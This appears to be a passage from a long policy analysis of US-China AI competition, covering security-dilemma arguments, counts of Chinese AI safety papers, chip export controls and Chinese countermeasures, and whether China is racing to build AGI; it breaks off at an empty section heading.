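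The growth after that coincided with two events. In late 2014 the American defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, introduced the "Third Offset", a strategy that many Chinese analysts saw as a plan to use AI to keep the American military lead. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat one of the world's best Go players. The most cited of the 140 articles is about AlphaGo's military potential. One of its authors, Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University, warned elsewhere that an army that falls behind in AI may never catch up, because it may not have time to do so during a war.

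A company built AlphaGo to play a game, so military strategists who saw a threat in it were reacting to what the technology might make possible. American reassurances about intentions would have done little to calm them.

Americans were anxious too. Commentators in Washington claimed that China was winning the AI race, while the Chinese authors wrote mostly about their own army's backwardness and how to narrow the gap. The Lancaster study concludes that these fears have led both countries to invest more in military AI and could become self-fulfilling as a result.

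The evidence for that conclusion is suggestive at best. Any army compares itself with the strongest one, so a high word count shows attention but not necessarily fear. People who write about military AI also tend to favour it, as the study acknowledges, and American progress is a good argument for a bigger Chinese budget. Only a few authors urged caution, including Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned that AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the army.

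The White House published two reports on AI strategy in 2016, and in July 2017 China's State Council issued a national AI plan that some analysts found very similar. This resemblance is the best sign that American actions changed Chinese policy, and the order of events fits. But a government may copy a rival out of admiration as easily as out of fear, and the study notes that some Chinese AI initiatives were older than the American reports. The study also attributes the Biden administration's chip controls to American talk of a Chinese lead, but a collection of Chinese articles can't establish that link.

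### Chinese scholars on the dilemma

Some Chinese scholars describe the security dilemma themselves. Cai Cuihong, a specialist in American studies at Fudan University, published *Shared safety responsibility* in China Daily on 14 May 2026, while Trump was in China. Cai (2026) described a "deeper paradox": the harder each side seeks security through technological advantage, the more insecurity both may create if they have no shared guardrails.

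Cai argues that once AI is in products, factories and infrastructure, distrust of the other country's AI can disrupt ordinary trade as well. She also argues that many of the dangers become visible only after companies have deployed a system at scale, when the rules are already out of date. She doesn't expect either country to stop competing, but she thinks they can compete more safely if they report incidents to each other, compare testing methods, and keep lines of communication open for a crisis.

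She attaches conditions to this. She says China would not accept one country's test results as an international standard, and that safety evaluation must not become a pretext for "intrusive audits" of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data or core engineering. She also objects to using safety as a general reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services or the movement of researchers. These conditions are understandable from a country under export controls, but they make verification harder.

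Cai has expressed similar views to a Chinese audience, which makes it more likely that she means what she wrote in China Daily. The article could otherwise be dismissed as a message for foreigners, because China Daily is a state-owned newspaper that publishes in English. In August, she gave a long interview to a Chinese news site, published in English as Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). She said that three American administrations had used different tools but shared the premise that China is their country's most important competitor in AI. She recommended much the same cooperation as in May. When the interviewer asked whether more American pressure might make Chinese AI stronger, she replied that this was possible but not automatic, and that pressure could also keep China behind.

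The interview also covers a dispute over a data centre in Utah, in which somebody accused local opponents of having links to China. It was later conceded that there was no evidence for this. Cai thinks the talk of national security was used to hide a conflict over local interests.

Xiao Qian (2026) wrote about American beliefs more generally in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*. She discussed a US House committee report, "Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must", on how China acquires advanced AI, and wrote that such beliefs were shaping American policy "whether fully substantiated or not". That may well be true, but it leaves open whether the committee was right about China.

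Americans have made similar arguments. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, quoted Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who expects leaders who can't see the other side's safety work to "understandably assume the worst". Sheehan, Cai and Xiao all know the subject well, but their agreement doesn't test the hypothesis they share.

### Counting safety papers

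A count of papers may seem a better guide than speeches to what a country cares about, because research takes more effort. The usual figures for China come from Concordia AI. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) gave an average of nearly 15 Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety a month over the previous six months. Thorbecke, drawing on the group's 2026 report, wrote that monthly output rose by roughly 60% from June 2025 to April 2026. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, using Concordia's online database, reported a rise from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 by mid-2026.

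These figures are reasonably consistent. Growth from 15 papers a month in early 2024 to about 55 in mid-2026 is roughly 75% a year, as is a rise of 60% in ten months. For comparison, Nathan Labenz, who made the trip for Cognitive Revolution, estimated that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred papers a month. The estimate is very loose, but it puts the difference well below a factor of ten.

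The count of papers is good evidence against the claim that Chinese researchers ignore frontier risks, but much weaker evidence about the government's intentions. A state determined to win a race also needs models that obey it, so it might fund much the same research as a state seeking security, just as either might accept an invitation to talks. The count also doesn't measure safety's share of Chinese AI research, which would be unchanged if the whole field had grown just as fast.

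Funding also affects the number of papers. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent safety organisations in China have almost no money, and that laws on charities and foreign non-profits make it hard to fund them. State-backed institutions do much of the work instead. One of them, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, accounts for about a tenth of the papers in Concordia's database. The article also describes people in Beijing who would have liked to work on AI safety full-time but had no career path to follow. The count can therefore be low even when there is a good deal of concern about safety, and it may rise partly because of new funding.

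Counts of what companies disclose are less encouraging. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found published safety results for 31 of them, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Concordia found that five of China's ten leading developers had published results with at least one release in the past year, according to Thorbecke. Both findings can be correct, because the first counts models over more than five years and the second counts companies over one. A writer's choice of figure can therefore make Chinese developers look almost wholly negligent or about half responsible.

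SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, so the 3.6% can't show that Chinese companies are worse. A company that published no test results may also still have run tests. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* describes how Z.ai, a Chinese developer, published a list of software flaws that its model had found. The list later disappeared from the company's website, which now says that future findings will go through state databases. Americans who see only that nothing is published may take this for indifference.

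### Interviews and experiments

Interviews can reveal beliefs that nobody has written down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, describes a trip to Washington during which several people said the United States needed a larger lead over China before it could comfortably slow down AI development. When Qian asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

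Qian compared six common beliefs about China's advantages with the evidence. On talent, for instance, 87 of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025, although people point to well-known researchers who have moved back to China. Qian concludes that the problem is more psychological than technical, because anxious people pick out the evidence that confirms their fear.

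This kind of check gives direct evidence of whether a belief was false, but a few conversations on one trip aren't a representative sample of American officials. Somebody who overrates China's talent pool may also still be right about China's aims. Wanting a larger lead without naming a figure isn't necessarily irrational. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that knows it is further ahead can take more safety precautions.

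Experiments are better at showing cause and effect because researchers assign information at random. To test the effect of arms-race language, a survey can randomly give one group an article about an AI race with China and another group a neutral article, then ask both about military spending or cooperation. A clear difference between the groups' answers must then come from the articles. Kim's survey experiment, which found that Americans took hostile acts more seriously than friendly ones, used the same design.

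The result is hard to apply to governments. Unlike officials, members of the public have no department to defend and are not lobbied, and the effect of one article may wear off within days. A crisis simulation with experienced officials would be closer to how governments decide. The organisers could tell some teams that a rival's AI system had malfunctioned, leave other teams to guess what had happened, and compare how far each escalated. But such games usually have few players, and they all know it is a game.

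### From the text to the decision

Besides the double meaning of *anquan*, people who work from translated texts can miss that a phrase is a political slogan. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi endorsed 开源开放, "open source and openness". According to *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter from the Australian think tank ASPI, the Wall Street Journal and others took this as support for open-source AI models, but the phrase is a political slogan from 2017 that seems to refer to sharing more broadly. Xi's endorsement may still have encouraged open-source models. During the conference, Alibaba announced that its latest model would be open-source, although the previous one had been closed.

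Selective quotation can mislead even when the translation is accurate. The TC260 requirements that warn of models copying themselves also list, among the main security risks, content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. Wasil and Durgin quote both passages, but quoting only one could make Beijing look either worried about runaway AI or interested only in censorship. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes sample questions for testing models under a Chinese safety standard, some of which check whether a model knows that advocating human rights can threaten state power. A count of all Chinese documents on AI "safety" would include that standard.

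The people who write the texts also rarely decide policy. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarised the views of Cai, Xiao and others after the May 2026 summit, and cautioned that these views did not reflect official policy, though they helped shape the debate. Some experts have more direct influence. ChinaTalk points out that Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory also chairs the TC260 working group on AI safety standards. His remarks about testing are therefore a better guide to future Chinese rules than the same remarks from a professor with no such post.

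A text can accurately record what a decision-maker believed without showing that the belief caused the decision. Minutes or memos would be much stronger evidence if they showed officials giving the belief as their reason to colleagues they had no need to impress. Governments usually withhold such papers for decades.

Researchers can test whether a belief drove a policy by looking at what happened when the belief changed. By late 1961, American intelligence had established that there was no missile gap in the Soviet Union's favour, yet the Kennedy administration went on to build a much larger missile force. The false belief may have helped to start the build-up, but it can't explain why the build-up continued. The same test would work for AI if convincing evidence showed that China was further behind than Washington had thought. If US restrictions and the rush to develop AI then continued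 unchanged, fear of losing the lead was probably not the main reason for them.

Disagreements inside a government can help as well, because officials who have the same interests but different beliefs should want different policies. Such cases are hard to find. Bessent and Lutnick disagreed about the chip restrictions of November 2026, but Cai notes that their departments have different priorities. Each man might have taken the same position whatever he believed about China.

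To show that the rival reacted, researchers need the same kind of evidence from the rival's government, such as a Chinese budget paper that cites an American measure as the reason for new spending. A speech blaming Washington is weaker evidence, because a government that had already decided to spend the money would have good reason to give the same speech.

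## Chip export controls and China's drive for self-sufficiency

Many Chinese officials and scholars believe that the United States wants to stop China from becoming its equal, and the chip controls are their main evidence. American officials say the controls target China's military, but they have also given other reasons since 2022, some of which support the Chinese view. Beijing's belief therefore seems to be more than a misreading of a military precaution.

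### What Washington restricted in 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of powerful chips for training AI models, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100. It also restricted the machinery, parts and expert help that Chinese factories need to make their own advanced chips.

The department gave a military reason for the controls, claiming that China's army used supercomputers to improve the design and testing of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles (quoted in Kot, 2025, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford thesis). Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said Washington was not seeking a "decoupling". Janet Yellen, then treasury secretary, denied any intention to stifle China's modernisation.

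Three weeks before the rule, though, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, gave a broader reason in a speech. He said that staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips was no longer enough, and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Both aims could produce the same rule, but a military precaution can stop once the army has lost its supply, while any Chinese progress reduces a lead. Some Americans also doubted the narrow military explanation. Kot quotes an analyst who thought the controls would block China's path to becoming an "advanced economic peer".

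In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could breach American rules, because the chips had probably been made in violation of US export controls. China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls to "restrain and suppress China", according to Shine's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'*. Because a Chinese company had designed the chips, it was harder for Washington to present the warning as a way to keep American goods from the Chinese army.

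### Measures and countermeasures

The 2022 rule restricted chips based partly on how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia slowed that connection and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that in October 2023 the Commerce Department switched to performance density, roughly the computing power per unit of chip area, and extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop resale. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20.

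China responded mostly with minerals. It had required export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, since August 2023, and it produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium. Several later steps came within days of an American one:

| American measure | Chinese measure |
|---|---|
| 17 October 2023: tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | 20 October 2023: licences for graphite exports |
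| 2 December 2024: further controls on equipment and memory chips | 3 December 2024: ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States |
| 2 April 2025: tariffs on most of the world | 4 April 2025: licences for seven rare earth elements |
| 29 September 2025: the Affiliates Rule | 9 October 2025: wider rare earth controls |

The Affiliates Rule applied American blacklists to any company at least half owned by companies already on them. China's Commerce Ministry counted it among 20 hostile measures in 20 days, according to the Global Times article *US' over 20 suppressive measures in just 20 days undermine atmosphere* (2025).

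Judging by the dates, the Chinese measures were very likely responses, but officials must have prepared some of them in advance, because they could not have drafted a licensing system for graphite in three days. One measure followed a tariff, which had little to do with chips.

China's retaliation also worked, as its mineral controls helped push Washington to back down in 2025 (The Straits Times, *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*, 2026). Trump and Xi agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, that October. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year (Swanson, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, 2025), and China suspended its ban on mineral exports. The threats produced a bargain, whereas in the spiral model they only make things worse. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit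 understanding in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting the minerals.

### The chips Beijing held back

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China by requiring a licence, and in July it reversed that decision. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. At the end of July, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a back door, a hidden way for outsiders to track the chip or switch it off.

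Nvidia denied that the H20 had a backdoor, and nobody has publicly shown that it did. But the suspicion had a basis, because American lawmakers had proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to report their location so that officials could detect smuggling. For an owner in Shanghai, such a chip would pass information to a foreign government. The bill was meant to make legal sales safer, but it gave Beijing a reason to discourage them.

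By December 2025 Chinese officials had discouraged or even forbidden leading companies from using the H20, according to Asia Financial's *US Begins Reviewing Licences For Sale of H200 Chips to China*. That month Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which is almost six times as powerful. Some supporters of the sales argued that the earlier restrictions had helped Chinese chipmakers. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and others in the administration thought American chips would discourage Huawei from trying so hard to catch up. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, opposed the sales because he considered these chips "the one thing holding China back in AI". Beijing could find support for its suspicion in both positions, since both aimed to hold China back.

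The January 2026 rules capped a company's sales to China at half of its sales to American customers and required testing in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Testing every chip in an American laboratory would do little to reassure anyone worried about back doors.

Few chips arrived at first. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had reached China. Chinese companies did want the chips. According to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, while several big internet companies had received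 only about 10,000 each. On the unofficial market, the price of an eight-chip server had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000).

Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference (running a finished model), but was prepared to let in limited numbers of Nvidia H200s for training, where Chinese chips were weaker. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. In November it stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

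### From chips to models

In June 2026 Washington applied export controls to specific AI models, apparently for the first time. It ordered the American company Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for foreigners, including those living in the United States and its own foreign staff. Anthropic briefly switched the models off for everybody instead of sorting customers by nationality, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

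Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from finding flaws in software. The order did not specifically target China, where Anthropic did not officially sell its models. But foreign companies learned that Washington could cut off access to a model overnight, which gave them a good reason to have their own.

A dispute over Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, followed that summer. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had used distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, to copy Fable 5. He also said Moonshot had used advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Bessent threatened sanctions. Moonshot credited its own architectural changes, according to NDTV's *China Accuses US Of "AI Hegemonism" Amid Row Over Copied Models*.

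Anthropic had reported in February that it linked 3.4 million exchanges with its models to Moonshot, many through fraudulent accounts. That makes the accusation more plausible, but those exchanges can't show that Moonshot copied Fable 5, because Anthropic didn't release it until June. Moonshot's explanation doesn't rule out copying, because a company can improve its architecture and distil a rival's model at the same time.

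China's Commerce Ministry called the American threats "AI hegemonism" and claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to The News International's *China vs US tech rivalry escalates as Beijing accuses Washington*. Around the same time, a Chinese government database listed what it called a back door in Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, saw these exchanges as a sign that distrust was spreading into AI security, where the two governments most needed to cooperate.

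### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that could not import the best chips could still rent them in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 and that smuggled chips would supply another 7%.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close this route. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese-owned companies more computing power than about 750 H100s or H200s (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). They also need a licence for most shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of smuggling to China.

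Washington said it was closing a loophole, but from Beijing's side, Chinese companies lost something they had been allowed to do the week before. The exemptions fit a limited aim better than a plan to hold back the whole economy, since Chinese companies can still use foreign data centres for shopping and social media recommendations and rent chips inside the United States. But having to rent computing power in the United States would not much reassure a government that fears being cut off.

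China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen summit. China's suspension of its minerals ban was due to expire on 27 November, so Beijing could have retaliated by letting it lapse. Instead, it extended the suspension by two months.

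Beijing's view of American politics may explain this restraint. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said Beijing blamed the new rule on divisions within the administration and so had reason to stay on good terms with Trump, in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Chen Hong, a Chinese academic, attributed technological containment partly to "departmental power struggles", in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. If officials in Beijing agree, they may think the president can still restrain the people behind the rule. Beijing's restraint may not last, though. On 29 November the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said controls would tighten if Washington confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

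### Telling civilian from military use

Since the 1990s, American policy had been to approve exports for civilian use and refuse those that would directly and significantly strengthen China's army. This works only if officials can tell the two apart. Kot calls this ability "dual-use distinguishability" and argues that it depends on a country's economy as well as on the technology. It is low when companies must do what the state wants and when civilian and military industries share their work. Kot finds that both conditions increasingly hold in China, especially under Xi, and that Washington therefore moved from refusing particular buyers to restricting the whole country.

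Suppose a Chinese cloud company orders 10,000 chips to run a shopping assistant, and a month later the army asks to use some of them for battle simulations. Even if the company was honest when it placed the order, it may be unable to refuse, and the American official who approved the order would probably never find out.

Reuters reviewed more than 100 tenders and academic papers and found that organisations linked to China's military had sought Nvidia H200 chips on the grey market, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025). This makes it hard to dismiss the concern about military use as a pretext, though it doesn't show how much the chips would add to China's military power, or that civilian buyers pass theirs on to the military.

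Kot warns that a single case can exaggerate the contrast between American markets and Chinese state capitalism. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that the US government put Anthropic on a supply-chain blacklist in 2026 after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic was able to refuse, but a Chinese official could fairly cite the case as evidence that American companies are also pressured to serve the military.

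China still distinguishes between civilian and military users, which Washington has largely stopped doing. When China suspended its minerals ban, it kept the part that forbids sales to American military users, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes. The distinction is no easier for China to enforce than it was for Washington, since gallium sold to a civilian chipmaker can end up in a military radar.

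The controls may also have made Chinese companies harder to tell apart from the state. In December 2025 Chinese officials asked companies how many H200s they needed, and one proposal would have made them buy a set ratio of Chinese chips to H200s, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). An American who already regarded these companies as arms of the state would find this convincing evidence. But the controls can't be the only cause, because Beijing had begun a broad crackdown on its technology companies in late 2020.

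### Would China have done it anyway?

Critics say the export controls created the independent and less cooperative Chinese chip industry that they were supposed to prevent. The order of events counts against the strongest version of this claim. China set up a large state fund for chips in 2014, and in 2015 it published Made in China 2025, a plan to depend less on foreign suppliers in ten industries. Huawei launched its first Ascend chip for training AI in 2019. In July 2022, analysts found that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, was already making fairly advanced 7-nanometre chips.

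American pressure also began before 2022. In April 2018 Washington banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, because the company had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped most of its operations within weeks, and Trump lifted the ban that July after the company agreed to a large fine. The episode showed that Washington could bring a major Chinese company to a halt. In 2019 the United States blacklisted Huawei. China already had a policy of self-sufficiency, so these events explain at most why it became more urgent.

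Made in China 2025 also covered electric cars, and China became the world's largest producer of them without any comparable American embargo on their parts. China's chip industry might also have become less dependent on foreign suppliers without export controls. The comparison is imperfect, because advanced chips are harder to make and require equipment that only a few foreign suppliers sell.

The controls probably changed customers' behaviour more than anything else. Beijing had for years wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, but Nvidia's were better and came with familiar software. The controls left buyers with fewer alternatives to Chinese chips. Investors seem to think the controls still have this effect. The day after the November rule, SMIC's shares rose by as much as 9%, while those of the AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by more than 6%, according to The Business Times.

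The H200 sales come close to a test of whether relaxing the controls would slow self-sufficiency. Washington offered better chips and companies wanted them, but Beijing still limited imports. Beijing might have favoured its own industry whatever Washington did, or it might have learned from years of bans and reversals not to rely on an American licence. The episode doesn't show which explanation is right, because the offer came after three years of controls. It does suggest that lifting a restriction doesn't quickly undo its effects, particularly when some of the officials who lift it say they want to keep the other side dependent.

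Washington has reacted in much the same way to China's mineral controls. It has urged other countries to diversify their supplies, and at a meeting in Manila on 17 November Trump promoted deals to reduce reliance on "any single foreign supplier", as The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported. When a rival cuts off a government's supplies, that government can start to seek self-sufficiency even if it had no long-standing plan to do so.

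On this evidence, the controls sped up a policy that China already had. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong said of the November rule that Beijing's timeline "has accelerated but hasn't changed". The controls have not entirely failed, either. In the state-owned Global Times article *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026), an industry expert said that American models could stay ahead for "quite some time" because large training clusters are so expensive. Beijing's belief that Washington wanted to keep it behind in advanced chips was largely correct by October 2022, so the belief can't have created that aim. The self-fulfilling part is narrower. Chinese officials became less willing to rely on American technology even when it was available, and Americans could then cite this reluctance as further evidence of hostility.

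### When safety sounds like containment

Americans often argue for the same measures on grounds of safety and of staying ahead. Some supporters of the controls say that a larger lead would give American companies time to make their models safe. The order to Anthropic used export law against a jailbreak, an ordinary safety problem. The November rule also mixed these purposes, at least as seen from Beijing. The Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed it, and Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the American side of the AI dialogue. The rule came out eleven days before the next planned session. Xiao had advised both governments in September to avoid new restrictions just before a dialogue.

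The Chinese word *anquan* means both "security" and "safety", which makes it easier to connect export controls with AI safety. Beijing's standard complaint about the controls is that Washington stretches the concept of national security (*guojia anquan*). A writer who has made that complaint for years can apply the same argument to AI safety (AI *anquan*). The complaint about chips, which Chinese officials also raised in Geneva, then becomes a suspicion about safety proposals in general.

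Few prominent Chinese experts go as far as calling AI safety a trick. Cai and Xiao both accept that the dangers are real, but they question what Washington would do with the cooperation. The export controls give them reasons for doubt that a speech about shared risks can't remove.

Chinese suspicion of chip tracking could make a future AI safety agreement harder to verify. If the United States and China ever agreed to limit the training of dangerous models, each would need to check where the other's most powerful chips were, and location reporting is one of the few technical ways to do so. Chinese officials first encountered location reporting in an American bill against chip smuggling, and they treated it as a back door.

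## The belief that China is racing to build AGI first

Many American officials and company leaders believe that China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before the United States. The evidence only partly supports this belief. Several Chinese companies say they want AGI, but the government's published plans are mostly about getting AI into ordinary industries. Critics fear the belief could still come true, because Chinese leaders can hear Americans say that whoever comes second will lose permanently.

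The belief combines two claims. The first is that China is trying to reach AGI first, and the second is that the winner will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a term from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* that, as the Lowy Institute explains, means enough power for "complete world domination". In the assurance game, the first claim makes China seem less likely to prefer restraint, and the second raises the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff is high enough, the United States would prefer to race even with proof that China was not racing.

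### Who said it, and what they asked for

In 2017 China's State Council published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which takes the story from the New Yorker, traces how other companies used the same argument:

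| Who | The claim about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta (2018) | Chinese companies will pull ahead if American rules are stricter | Light rules on facial recognition |
| Alexandr Wang, Scale AI | China spends three times as much on AI | More military spending on AI |
| A website funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz (2024) | Safety rules would "let China take the lead" | Defeat of SB 1047, a Californian bill on safety testing |
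| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | China could overtake the United States economically and militarily | Tighter chip controls |
| OpenAI (2025) | American AI must prevail over "authoritarian AI" | Data centres, government contracts, looser copyright rules |

Nvidia argued that the United States would win by selling its technology to the world. When people use the same premise to argue both for withholding chips and for selling them, the policy probably depends on their other interests. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

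Some of these people were probably sincere. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, is very critical of the companies but thinks the early writings of Altman and Amodei show a deep conviction that the winner takes all. Biden's officials also had less commercial reason to promote this belief. Axios reported in January 2025 that every background conversation with his senior team came back to keeping China from getting ahead in AI. Transformer attributes Biden's chip controls partly to worry about AGI. That may be right, but Transformer also reports that senior officials became much more worried after ChatGPT, which came out a month after the October 2022 controls.

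### The Manhattan Project proposal

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security risks of trade with China, published its annual report. The first item in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, a comparison to the Second World War project that built the first atomic bombs. The commission wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give the programme a "DX rating", its highest priority, which obliges suppliers to fill the programme's orders before others.

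In one sentence, the commission defined AGI both as AI "as good as or better than" people in every field of thought and as AI that would beat the best human minds at every task. These are very different goals, so it was unclear what the programme would have had to build.

The commission offered little evidence of a Chinese race. Its almost 800-page report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending the American programme. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Another, Michael Kuiken, instead told Axios (2025) that AGI was where "everyone is headed" and that the United States had to be the first mover, an argument that does not depend on China having a programme.

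The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* noted that the report called the two countries "neck and neck", but that judgement was about emerging technologies in general. The commission asked for intelligence assessments of China's energy stockpiles, preparations for conflict and military communications, but not of whether China was trying to build AGI.

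### DeepSeek and the day of the inauguration

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public model of that kind, and anyone could download it. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, and Trump called the model a wake-up call for American industry.

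David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's executive order on AI, which he said had "hamstrung" American companies. Trump rescinded the order on the day R1 came out, so Sacks was using a Chinese success to defend a decision that Trump had already made for other reasons.

R1 was still evidence about capabilities, and it challenged the assumption that the chip controls would keep Chinese developers years behind. It was much weaker evidence about the Chinese state, because DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund rather than a government programme.

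### What Beijing has planned and paid for

The main official text is the AI Plus initiative, which the State Council issued in August 2025. It sets targets for spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life, and Transformer reports that it doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. China's top planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity.

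China's five-year plan of March 2026 promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This wording is cautious even if it refers to AGI, and it may commit Beijing to less than an American reader would assume, because the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), can also mean "general-purpose AI".

Published plans can't rule out a secret Chinese AGI project. The American government said nothing publicly about the Manhattan Project until it had dropped the bomb, and a Chinese equivalent wouldn't appear in a plan about AI for factories. But such a project would need enormous computing power, which is harder to hide, and Transformer found no sign that the Chinese government had tried to pool the country's computing power for one. Beijing also held back Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, which a government sprinting for AGI would be unlikely to do. It may be preparing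 for a longer contest, in which having its own chips matters more than a year's delay.

Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai) has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has invested in OpenAI. The comparison shows how much poorer Chinese start-ups are, but it is little evidence of state funding levels. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, a 2025 paper, cites a Bank of China plan, announced in January 2025, to invest 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) across the whole AI industry over five years. The paper also cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. A government that gives such an instruction considers AI strategically important, but it might do so without aiming for AGI.

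### What the Chinese laboratories want

Chinese companies are more direct about trying to build AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all named it as a goal, and so has Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a step toward artificial superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years.

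The term "AGI" doesn't always mean the same thing. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI. Both he and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao think that true AGI will need a body to act in the physical world. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution describes Chinese developers as "racing along other axes", such as efficiency and adoption.

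Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI gives a practical reason for China to concentrate on using AI: it has fewer advanced chips and less money to spend, but plenty of factories and industrial data. If she is right, part of China's restraint comes from these shortages and could end when they do. American officials who worry about this have a real concern, even if they are wrong about what Beijing is doing now.

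### The "dangerous fiction"

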